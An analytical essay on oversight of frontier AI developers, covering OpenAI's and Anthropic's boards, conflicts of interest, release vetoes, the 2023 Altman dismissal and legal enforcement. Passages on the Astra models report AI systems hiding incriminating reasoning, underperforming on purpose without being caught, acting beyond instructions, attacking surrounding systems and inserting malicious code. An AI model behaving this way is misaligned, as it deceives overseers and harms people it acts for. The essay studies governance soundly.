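- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, once chaired the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard astrophysicist.

Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered the accelerating expansion of the universe. He was later Harvard's dean of science, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. He has no obvious background in AI safety, but he has spent decades deciding whether noisy data support a surprising conclusion. He has also written about how a model can give different answers to the same question, which affects safety testing. A trustee with those skills could spot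 a badly designed experiment in a Risk Report, though he might not know which attacks on a safeguard the testers had missed.

None of the four trustees is primarily an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee has two. The trustees mostly choose directors and advise, so they may be able to rely more on broad judgment than a committee that has to decide on a model within days. But they also have to vote on some Risk Reports themselves and choose directors who can judge technical evidence.

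The trustees are independent of Anthropic's management and investors while they serve. But in August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee, but if trustees can move straight into senior jobs there, some may hesitate to antagonize the people who would hire them. Anthropic could deal with this by requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company.

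### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company that the foundation is supposed to control. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, are observers.

The October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair who sat only on the foundation's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but neither met the requirement because they joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, described them as adding Wall Street pedigree before a possible stock market listing. Christiano's appointment on 9 September met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

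*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the break-in at Hugging Face. The foundation said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Both views could be right. If OpenAI had wanted only to satisfy the rule, it could have found someone far less likely to challenge it, but two foundation-only directors are still easy to outvote.

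The next table combines the directors' positions with the business ties that critics have listed. Not For Private Gain is the source for most of the ties, and *OpenAI Report Card* is the source for D'Angelo's Cerebras shares.

| Foundation director | On the company's board? | Known member of the SSC? | Business ties listed by critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
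| Sam Altman | Yes | No | Invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer; owns shares in Cerebras, a supplier |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No | None |
| Zico Kolter | Observer | Yes, chair | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
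| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None |
| David Vélez | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | No | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Paul Christiano | Observer | Yes | None, but he worked at OpenAI until 2021 |

If the committee has these five members and decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote to stop a release, and it has to come from someone who also sits on the company's board.

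Overlap has some advantages. Directors on both boards know the company's plans without a briefing, and a company board that shares members with the committee may be less likely to fight its decisions. Under the mission-only rule, both positions also require the same judgment on safety and security, in principle. But a director who has just approved a sales forecast that depends on a new model may find it hard to vote against releasing it.

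The overlap between the two boards probably matters most when the committee needs support from the rest of the foundation's board. The foundation's strongest power is to remove the company's directors, and nine of the 11 people who would vote on that are company directors themselves.

### What counts as independent

The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. If only employment counts, eight of the nine directors are independent, since only Altman works for OpenAI. If every tie in the table counts, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman are independent, and the board lacks the required majority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish its test for independence and say which directors pass it.

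The ties create competing incentives. A bank's chief executive may want the newest model early but has good reason to want it to be safe, because the bank will have to explain any failure to its customers and regulators. BNY and Nubank also have large businesses that don't depend on OpenAI. Vélez and Vince may know more about managing risk under regulation than most technology executives.

Owning part of a supplier is a greater concern, because a supplier earns more when OpenAI needs more computing power. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and D'Angelo both owned shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreements. D'Angelo sits on the safety committee. Delaying a model would not necessarily cost Cerebras money, and nothing public suggests that D'Angelo has voted with his shares in mind. But the committee has only about five votes,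 and outsiders don't know whether he recuses himself from decisions that could affect companies he invests in.

### Why experts tend to have ties

The people best able to judge a frontier model usually learned how to do it at a company that builds one, or from friends who work there. Kolter knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015. The field is so small that Christiano both worked for OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which he left in 2024 for a government job. His past at both companies may make him less partial to either.

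Excluding everyone with such a past would reduce the committee's conflicts of interest but make it more dependent on management. Suppose staff tell the committee that a test of a model's reasoning is reliable because the model could not have learned what the monitors look for. Someone who has trained models can ask whether any part of the training rewarded the model for passing those monitors. A retired judge might have excellent judgment and complete independence but not know to ask this, and would have to accept what staff said.

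Recent experience also goes out of date, so an expert director who stops doing technical work will gradually come to rely on the company's staff like everyone else. Christiano left OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT, though his later work in government kept him close to new models. Kolter told O'Brien that very few people, even among those working deeply in machine learning, had anticipated how capable AI would become.

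A former employee of the developer is usually a better choice than a current supplier, customer or investor, because someone who has left may keep friendships and habits of thought from the job but have no financial stake in the next release. Directors should still disclose any shares they kept. Neither the foundation's announcement nor Christiano's statement mentions whether he has a financial interest in OpenAI.

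### Advisers, training and disclosure

Outside advisers can fill the gaps in expertise that a small committee will always have. If a model comes close to the threshold for biological weapons, the committee could hire a virologist for two weeks to read the test records and question the people who ran the experiments. The committee should choose and pay the adviser itself, as it should with its own staff. It often won't be able to find an adviser without any ties, but two advisers with different ties, such as a former employee of a rival and an academic whom no developer funds, are unlikely to share all the same blind spots.

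Advisers can't vote, so the members still have to understand them. Training could help, although the evidence is weak. In the survey of 381 English board members for *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards*, those whose boards had done more leadership development thought their boards had more effect on patients' experience and on staff. But only 20% of the people approached replied, and they were judging their own boards. The 35 directors and executives in Victoria interviewed for *Governance of quality of care* wanted training tailored to quality issues, along with data that let them compare their service with others.

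The agreements already require annual training for directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, but it covers their legal duties to each board, not AI. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver it, and it isn't publicly known whether the foundation has lawyers of its own. In a more useful exercise, committee members would review the evidence from a past case, such as the first agent messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026, and say what they would have requested next. They could then compare their answers with what happened.

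Disclosure is the easiest of these measures. The foundation could publish the committee's full membership, each member's financial interests in OpenAI and its customers, suppliers and rivals, and how often members stepped aside. Christiano's other job, as a government adviser, provides a precedent for stepping aside. He no longer takes part there in any matter involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of a model. This avoids a serious conflict of interest but deprives the government of one of its most experienced evaluators.

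Recusals can change who decides. If D'Angelo recused himself from a vote, Kolter and Christiano would hold half of the committee's votes instead of two-fifths. If all six directors with listed business ties recused themselves from a decision by the foundation's full board, five directors would remain, four of whom are on the safety committee.

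## What happens when a board says no

A committee with good evidence and expert members may object to a release without changing the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over the decision. OpenAI's board safety committee has formal authority over releases and has delayed some of them. It is not publicly known whether the committee could stop a release that management was determined to make.

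### How a board with the last word can decide very little

In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a board has the right to approve or reject every release. The board knows enough to judge a release for itself 10% of the time, and management knows enough 90% of the time.

| Who is informed | Share of cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The board, with or without management | 10% | The board follows its own judgment |
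| Management only | 90% × 90% = 81% | Management's proposal passes |
| Neither | 90% × 10% = 9% | Nobody proposes anything |

The 81% figure assumes that whether the board is informed doesn't depend on whether management is. It also assumes that management always proposes what it prefers, and that an uninformed board accepts the proposal because it believes management's proposals are on average better than doing nothing.

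The first assumption is unrealistic, since a real committee learns most of what it knows from management, but dropping it hardly changes the result. If the board is informed only when management is also informed, management's proposals still pass unexamined in 80% of cases.

Much more depends on the assumption that an uninformed board says yes. A committee with a right of approval could refuse every release it doesn't understand. That would block nine releases in ten, and no company would tolerate it for long. But if management expected the committee to do this even occasionally, it would have a strong reason to keep the directors informed.

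Most of management's proposals may be fine. Suppose an informed board would reject 5% of them, and the company makes 24 releases a year, which is about OpenAI's pace for significant models in the autumn of 2026. A board that knew less would then reject about one release every eight years, and each year it would approve about one that an informed board would have rejected.

Aghion and Tirole also identified a drawback to a well-informed board. Managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to develop proposals. This is probably a minor problem for AI releases, because a developer's staff have many other reasons to finish a model. It could matter more for safety work if engineers stop designing new safeguards because the directors always want something different.

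### Two requests for a delay

In November 2025, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told O'Brien that the committee could request delays "until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He also said the agreements OpenAI had just signed with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

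In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's many requests for data had also delayed other models. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, says Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority. He did not identify the models, and the length of the delays and the reasons for them are not public either.

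Kolter had chaired the committee for about 20 months by then. Two formal requests in that time is far more than the board in the example above would make, so the committee probably either knows more than that board or disagrees with management more often.

The lack of pushback is encouraging, but it also means that these requests did not test the veto, which matters most when management wants to go ahead anyway. Management may have agreed quickly because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked for a week that the engineers needed in any case. Kolter had some reason to present his committee as effective, and OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. But he was under oath, and people at OpenAI would know if he had invented the delays.

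### The release of Astra

The committee reportedly cleared GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyber capability, before its release on 3 September 2026. The evidence is thin. A TechCrunch report republished as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) says the committee "has the final say" on new models and gives Astra as an example. If that is right, the committee must at least have allowed the launch.

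But the report doesn't describe any review, vote or condition. OpenAI's two announcements about Astra's safety that week do not mention the committee, and the company's Preparedness Framework assigns the decision to the chief executive. "Clearance" could therefore mean that the committee voted after two days of hard questions, or that no director objected. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's safety practices after its recent security incidents.

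The evidence OpenAI published would have given the directors plenty to discuss. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

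Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded.

A careful committee could have approved the release on this evidence, particularly since OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cyber functions. It could just as reasonably have asked for more work on monitoring first. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee did either, or whether it proposed any of the limits on access.

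### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the public explanation from Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what someone had asked it to do without checking back for directions.

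The decision had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it.

It isn't publicly known whether the committee had a part in the cancellation, and neither Ray nor Jackson mentions it. Management may have cancelled the model on its own, the committee may have objected, or management may have expected an objection and acted first. Jain's role as spokesperson doesn't settle this, because a company might well ask its head of safety to explain a decision its directors had forced on it.

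The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but it is almost no evidence about the committee's veto. Although Paul Christiano had joined the committee 19 days before the cancellation, OpenAI had already paused some training in August, before he arrived. On 1 September it had also said that models with Astra's cyber abilities must meet "a very high standard for alignment", and a more deceptive successor would have failed that standard whoever was on the committee.

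### Why the number of objections says little

Committees that differ greatly in quality can object to the same number of releases. Each of the three hypothetical committees below objects to two out of 50.

| Share of releases the committee understands | Share it would object to if it understood them all | Objections it makes | Objections it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 10% | 2 | 3 |
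| 10% | 40% | 2 | 18 |

The committee in the first row has little to object to, possibly because management anticipates its objections and fixes or drops bad releases before they reach it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. A committee like this may have great influence even if it almost never uses its veto.

Directors may understand a model's problems and approve its release anyway. They may trust the chief executive's judgment more than their own, or they may not want to be the person who ruins a launch. From outside, a committee that defers to management looks the same as one whose objections management anticipates, because both approve nearly everything. Someone with access to the company's internal records could tell them apart.

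| Evidence | If management anticipates objections | If the committee defers |
|---|---|---|
| Launches that staff delayed or dropped before the committee's review | Several, with notes or messages about what the committee would accept | Few, or none that mention the committee |
| The plan first shown to the committee and the plan at launch | Already cautious, and tighter still if directors ask about a gap | Much the same, even when directors had doubts |
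| Problems that outsiders find after launch | Mostly ones that nobody at the company had seen | Some that were in the committee's own papers |
| The response to a briefing with an important test missing | The committee sends it back | The committee approves it |

A committee could run the last of these tests itself by having an outside assessor prepare a practice briefing with something missing. OpenAI could also publish annual counts of reviews, requests for data, delays and changed launch plans. These would reveal no trade secrets, and the counts of requests and changes would show whether the committee does more than approve launches.

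Some of the public evidence suggests the committee is fairly active, since a committee that always deferred would not keep asking for more data. Testimony at the same trial from Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, is less encouraging. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", according to Not For Private Gain. The question was about research, not vetoes, but the safety committee is part of the nonprofit's board.

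### November 2023

A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's board used it on Friday 17 November 2023. The board then had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chair, Greg Brockman. The other four, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

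The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. By the end of the weekend, it had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and offered jobs to employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

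Altman returned four days after the dismissal, following what Stokel-Walker calls "an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

Employees had several reasons to side with Altman. Many admired him, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it had acted. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

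The directors also came under direct pressure. Toner said a company lawyer used what she considered an intimidation tactic, arguing that the directors would be breaching their legal duties if they stayed and the company fell apart (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*). She thought this was wrong because their first duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not the company's survival.

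The board had the right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision, but the board could not run OpenAI if nearly everyone who worked there left for Microsoft.

People still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. WilmerHale's review for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

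Toner said at the time that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. This fits the review's finding, because directors who don't trust what the chief executive tells them can't supervise safety or anything else. A third explanation is that the dismissal was the end of a power struggle. Altman had criticized Toner over a research paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, and she later said he had tried to get her removed from the board. All three explanations could be partly true.

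People also disagree about why the board lost. Some think no board can hold out against investors and employees who stand to lose billions of dollars, while others think this board handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders. The directors might have kept more support if they had published specific examples of what Altman had done and had a successor ready whom the staff respected. But a better explanation would not have changed the value of the employees' shares or Microsoft's willingness to hire them, so the directors could easily have lost anyway.

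The new board had the same legal power over Altman as the old one. In December 2023, OpenAI published guidelines that still let its directors overrule him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss...* described the new board as "a lot friendlier" to him. The board's authority in practice had probably fallen, since everyone at OpenAI now knew how the last attempt to use it had ended.

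This history is a poor guide to how staff would react to a delayed launch. Unlike a dismissal, a delay leaves everyone in their job under the same boss, and the company doesn't immediately need a new leader. November 2023 is more relevant if management ignores the committee. The foundation's directors would then have to consider removing the company's directors or its chief executive, and they would face much the same threats as the directors did then.

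### Delay, condition or refusal

The committee has milder options than refusing a model outright. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day in extra profit for 120 days, until a better model replaces it.

| Decision | Lost profit | What the committee needs to show | Cost if the committee is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch by 14 days for another test | $140 million | An important question has no answer yet | People get the model two weeks late |
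| For 60 days, withhold functions that earn 10% of the profit | $60 million | Those functions carry a particular risk | Some legitimate users have to wait |
| Refuse the release | $1.2 billion | No available safeguard makes the model safe enough | People never get a useful model |

Members of OpenAI's committee owe their duty to the mission, so they should not count the profit lost by blocking a release as a reason to approve it. But investors and employees will notice the loss, so its size is a reasonable guide to how hard they will resist the decision.

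Delays and conditions also require less proof than refusals. A director can justify a delay by pointing to a missing test. Justifying a refusal takes a confident judgment about a model that its own builders may not fully understand. Unsure directors can vote for more data without accusing anyone of recklessness, which makes a majority easier to find, and management can accept a delay without admitting that it was about to make a serious mistake. Kolter's account fits this pattern, with many requests for data, two formal requests for a delay and no refusals.

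OpenAI attached conditions to Astra's release, regardless of who proposed them. It first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cybersecurity functions and planned to widen access later. Such conditions also have drawbacks, including for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Security teams trying to find flaws before attackers do would also have to wait for the advanced functions.

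The committee's smaller powers, such as delaying a release, still depend on its power to refuse one. In the example above, a 14-day delay costs the company 14 days of profit and a refusal costs it all 120. A management that cares only about profit should agree to the delay if it thinks the chance of a refusal would otherwise be above 14/120, or about 12%. More generally, if a model will earn money for *L* days, such a management should accept a delay of *D* days when it thinks the chance of a refusal would otherwise be greater than *D*/*L*. If nobody believes the committee would ever refuse a model, this kind of management has no reason to agree to even a short delay.

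The threat of a refusal weakens when models are released faster. If a better model will arrive after 40 days instead of 120, the company loses much less from a refusal, and management will prefer a 14-day delay only if the chance of refusal exceeds 35%. This may already be happening. OpenAI said it would keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra to build future versions of GPT-6, and the GPT-6.2 generation followed by November, so for customers the cancellation was more like a delay of a month or two.

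A committee can also rely too much on small delays. Each one pushes the launch closer to customers' contract deadlines and the next marketing event, so the directors may put off deciding whether to release the model until that decision is hardest to make. They can reduce this risk by saying at the start of a delay what evidence would end it and what they will do if the new test goes badly.

### What a release veto does not cover

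A model's design can create risks that a committee can do little about by the time it reviews the release. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026), published the day Astra came out, described experts' alarm over a method OpenAI had used to make the model more efficient. OpenAI's engineers had chosen that method long before the launch. A committee that objected to it in September could have refused the model or asked for more monitoring, but undoing the choice would presumably have meant retraining much of the model.

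Some objections are to the research itself. In November 2026, Christiano said of AI labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Even if the rest of the committee agreed, refusing releases would not stop the research, because OpenAI could keep improving its algorithms without selling the results.

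The committee may have other ways to act, since its responsibilities cover development as well as releases. But halting a release is the strongest measure mentioned in published accounts of the agreements, and it is unclear from them whether the committee can halt a training run.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting a large one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI first warned about Astra's cyber capabilities, it also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. None of these pauses was a decision about a release. OpenAI described the training pauses as the company's own decisions and did not say whether its board's safety committee had asked for them or approved the restart.

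Refusing a release can also leave a dangerous model running inside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra was too deceptive to sell, but OpenAI still has it and is building on the same base model. Jain told reporters that the company wants development to be safe both for models inside the company and for those with users. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI has introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model that fails should not reach employees. This process is the closest thing to a veto over internal use, but OpenAI does not say in its announcement who decides whether a model has passed, or whether the committee is told about failures.

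New evidence can also arrive after the committee has decided. When OpenAI released Astra, it called the model its most aligned to date. Twenty-five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects, according to Jackson. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had said were real. The power to halt releases is no use once a model is out, so the committee would need to be able to restrict or withdraw it.

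Even without new evidence, a company may loosen the safeguards that made a release acceptable. OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It planned to keep adjusting them to reduce interruptions, and to give more people access to the advanced cyber functions. Those changes may be sensible, since overly strict safeguards block legitimate work. But OpenAI could make them gradually over several months without releasing a new model. If the directors approved Astra because its safeguards were strict, they should have required OpenAI to come back to them before relaxing them.

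## Legal duties and outside enforcement

A board safety committee may have the power to stop a release but never use it, or management may ignore its objections. Someone outside the company then has to intervene. Shareholders can sue directors who neglect safety, and governments can fine a developer or take it to court. These actions almost always come after something has gone wrong, because neither California's AI safety law nor the European Union's requires official approval before a developer releases a frontier model.

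### The duty of oversight

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a health care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. A plaintiff can show a breach by proving that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for bringing serious risks to the board, or that they had such a system and consciously failed to use it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

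In both situations, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who set up a mediocre reporting system, or who read a warning and honestly misjudged it, have not breached the duty. William Allen, the judge in the 1996 case, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

The bar for holding directors liable is high, partly because disasters look preventable afterwards and few people would become directors if any disaster could cost them their savings. Most companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Suing is also difficult because the claim belongs to the company. Before getting access to emails or witnesses, a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must usually give specific reasons why at least half the board could not decide impartially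 whether to sue. Most of the evidence therefore comes from board minutes and papers, which shareholders can request if they have a proper purpose.

### Ice cream and aircraft

In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead after a lower court had dismissed it.

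Judging by its minutes, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several worrying test results before the outbreak, but the minutes contained no record of anyone telling the directors. Blue Bell replied that it had safety manuals, that the government inspected it and that its board received regular reports on operations. The court did not think this was enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board itself had to try to monitor it.

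The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery let shareholders sue the directors on both grounds. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee focused on financial risks, and management's occasional safety updates were mostly reassuring. After the first crash, the directors allegedly accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash mainly as a reputational problem for Boeing.

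Neither ruling found any director liable. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's specific allegations are true. Both cases settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. The money went to the companies, not to the victims' families, because the claims belonged to the companies. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. Shareholder suits can therefore change how a board works, but only if the company has lost enough that someone thinks a suit is worth bringing.

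### If the developer already has a committee

A developer with a safety committee that meets and receives reports has already done most of what Blue Bell and Boeing had allegedly failed to do. Having such a committee can protect directors even if it reports poorly to the full board, as a case about the software company SolarWinds shows. In an attack discovered in December 2020, hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' systems. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but neither had reported to the full board on it for roughly two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022 because it concluded that the reporting, though poor, did not amount to bad faith.

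A shareholder of an AI developer would probably have to show that directors saw a serious warning and deliberately did nothing. If nobody told OpenAI's committee about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, its members could hardly have ignored it on purpose. The law thus gives directors a strong reason to create a reporting system but a much weaker one to make it work well. OpenAI's directors have known about the danger since July 2026, so they would find a second attack of the same kind harder to explain.

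The *Caremark* duty is also easier to enforce when the company has broken a law than when it has taken a lawful risk that turned out badly, because courts generally leave business risks to directors. SB 53 may therefore matter more to directors than its modest fines would on their own. A shareholder would have a much better case if a committee learned that staff had skipped a legally required assessment and did nothing than if the shareholder merely thought the model too dangerous.

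Enforcement also depends on who can sue. Anthropic's public shareholders can now sue over anything that happens while they own shares. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so a public official would normally have to bring any suit against Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, who serve only on its board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

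A public benefit corporation's duty to weigh its public purpose is weaker still. Directors satisfy it by making an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. At a listed company, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the duty. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when that benefit "becomes costly".

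### SB 53 and the European code

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act apply to developers directly, whether or not a shareholder has lost money. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

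| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | The framework must describe governance practices that ensure staff carry it out | Someone must be responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and auditing serious risks |
| Role of the board | No committee required | A board committee or a suitable independent body should oversee risk |
| Following the framework | The developer must follow what it publishes | Signatories commit to carrying out their frameworks and keeping them up to date |
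| Report on a new model | Published by the time of release | Sent to the EU's AI Office by the time of release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025; powers to enforce them since August 2026 |

The code is much more specific about boards. It also expects the executive who monitors risk not to run research or product development, and it calls for an internal audit function or an equivalent. These are among the checks that most frameworks in the twelve-developer review lacked. A developer can comply with the Act without following the code, but it would have to explain why its own arrangements were adequate.

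SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. But a large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, which a veto over releases may not cover. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks.

The penalties differ greatly in size. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a law professor's comparison of AI companies' legal structures, cites a filing in which Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes, while 3% of the nine months' revenue is about $1 billion. Large developers may worry more about the publicity and lawsuits that follow a violation of SB 53 than about the fine.

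European officials also have a power closer to a veto. If they find a serious risk, they can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer for refusing. But developers don't need permission to launch, so officials would usually act after people had started using the model.

### The risk tiers OpenAI did not publish

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the preview or full release of GPT-5.6, or for GPT-6 Astra.

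OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, and the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI did assess all three releases under the Preparedness Framework.

That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, since OpenAI publicly rated Astra Critical. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. OpenAI could perhaps show that it assigned the tiers internally and that its framework did not require it to publish them. Otherwise the charge looks fairly strong, though no court has ruled on it.

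The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court itself, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if every missing tier counted separately.

Kolter's committee could have caught this problem without any knowledge of machine learning. An analyst comparing the framework with the Astra system card would have noticed the missing tiers in about an hour. The committee could then have asked management to publish the tiers before the launch or explain in writing why the law did not require it.

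### Enforcing the October 2025 agreements

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more influence over OpenAI's committee than any regulator, because their agreements deal directly with the committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and sets no fines. The state would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises, or use its general authority over charities, which it expressly reserved. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

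California also receives information that the public doesn't. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract that defines the committee's approval right, along with any important amendments, and must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to certain larger changes, such as a change in who controls the company. The state can hire experts to review those changes at the foundation's expense.

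These provisions protect the committee's formal authority better than its ability to use it. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum doesn't mention meetings with the safety committee or require anyone to tell the state when management overrides an objection. A dispute over a model released as quickly as Astra could start and end between two quarterly meetings. The attorneys general could fix this by asking to meet Kolter alone and requiring notice within a day or two of any refusal to follow the committee's decision.

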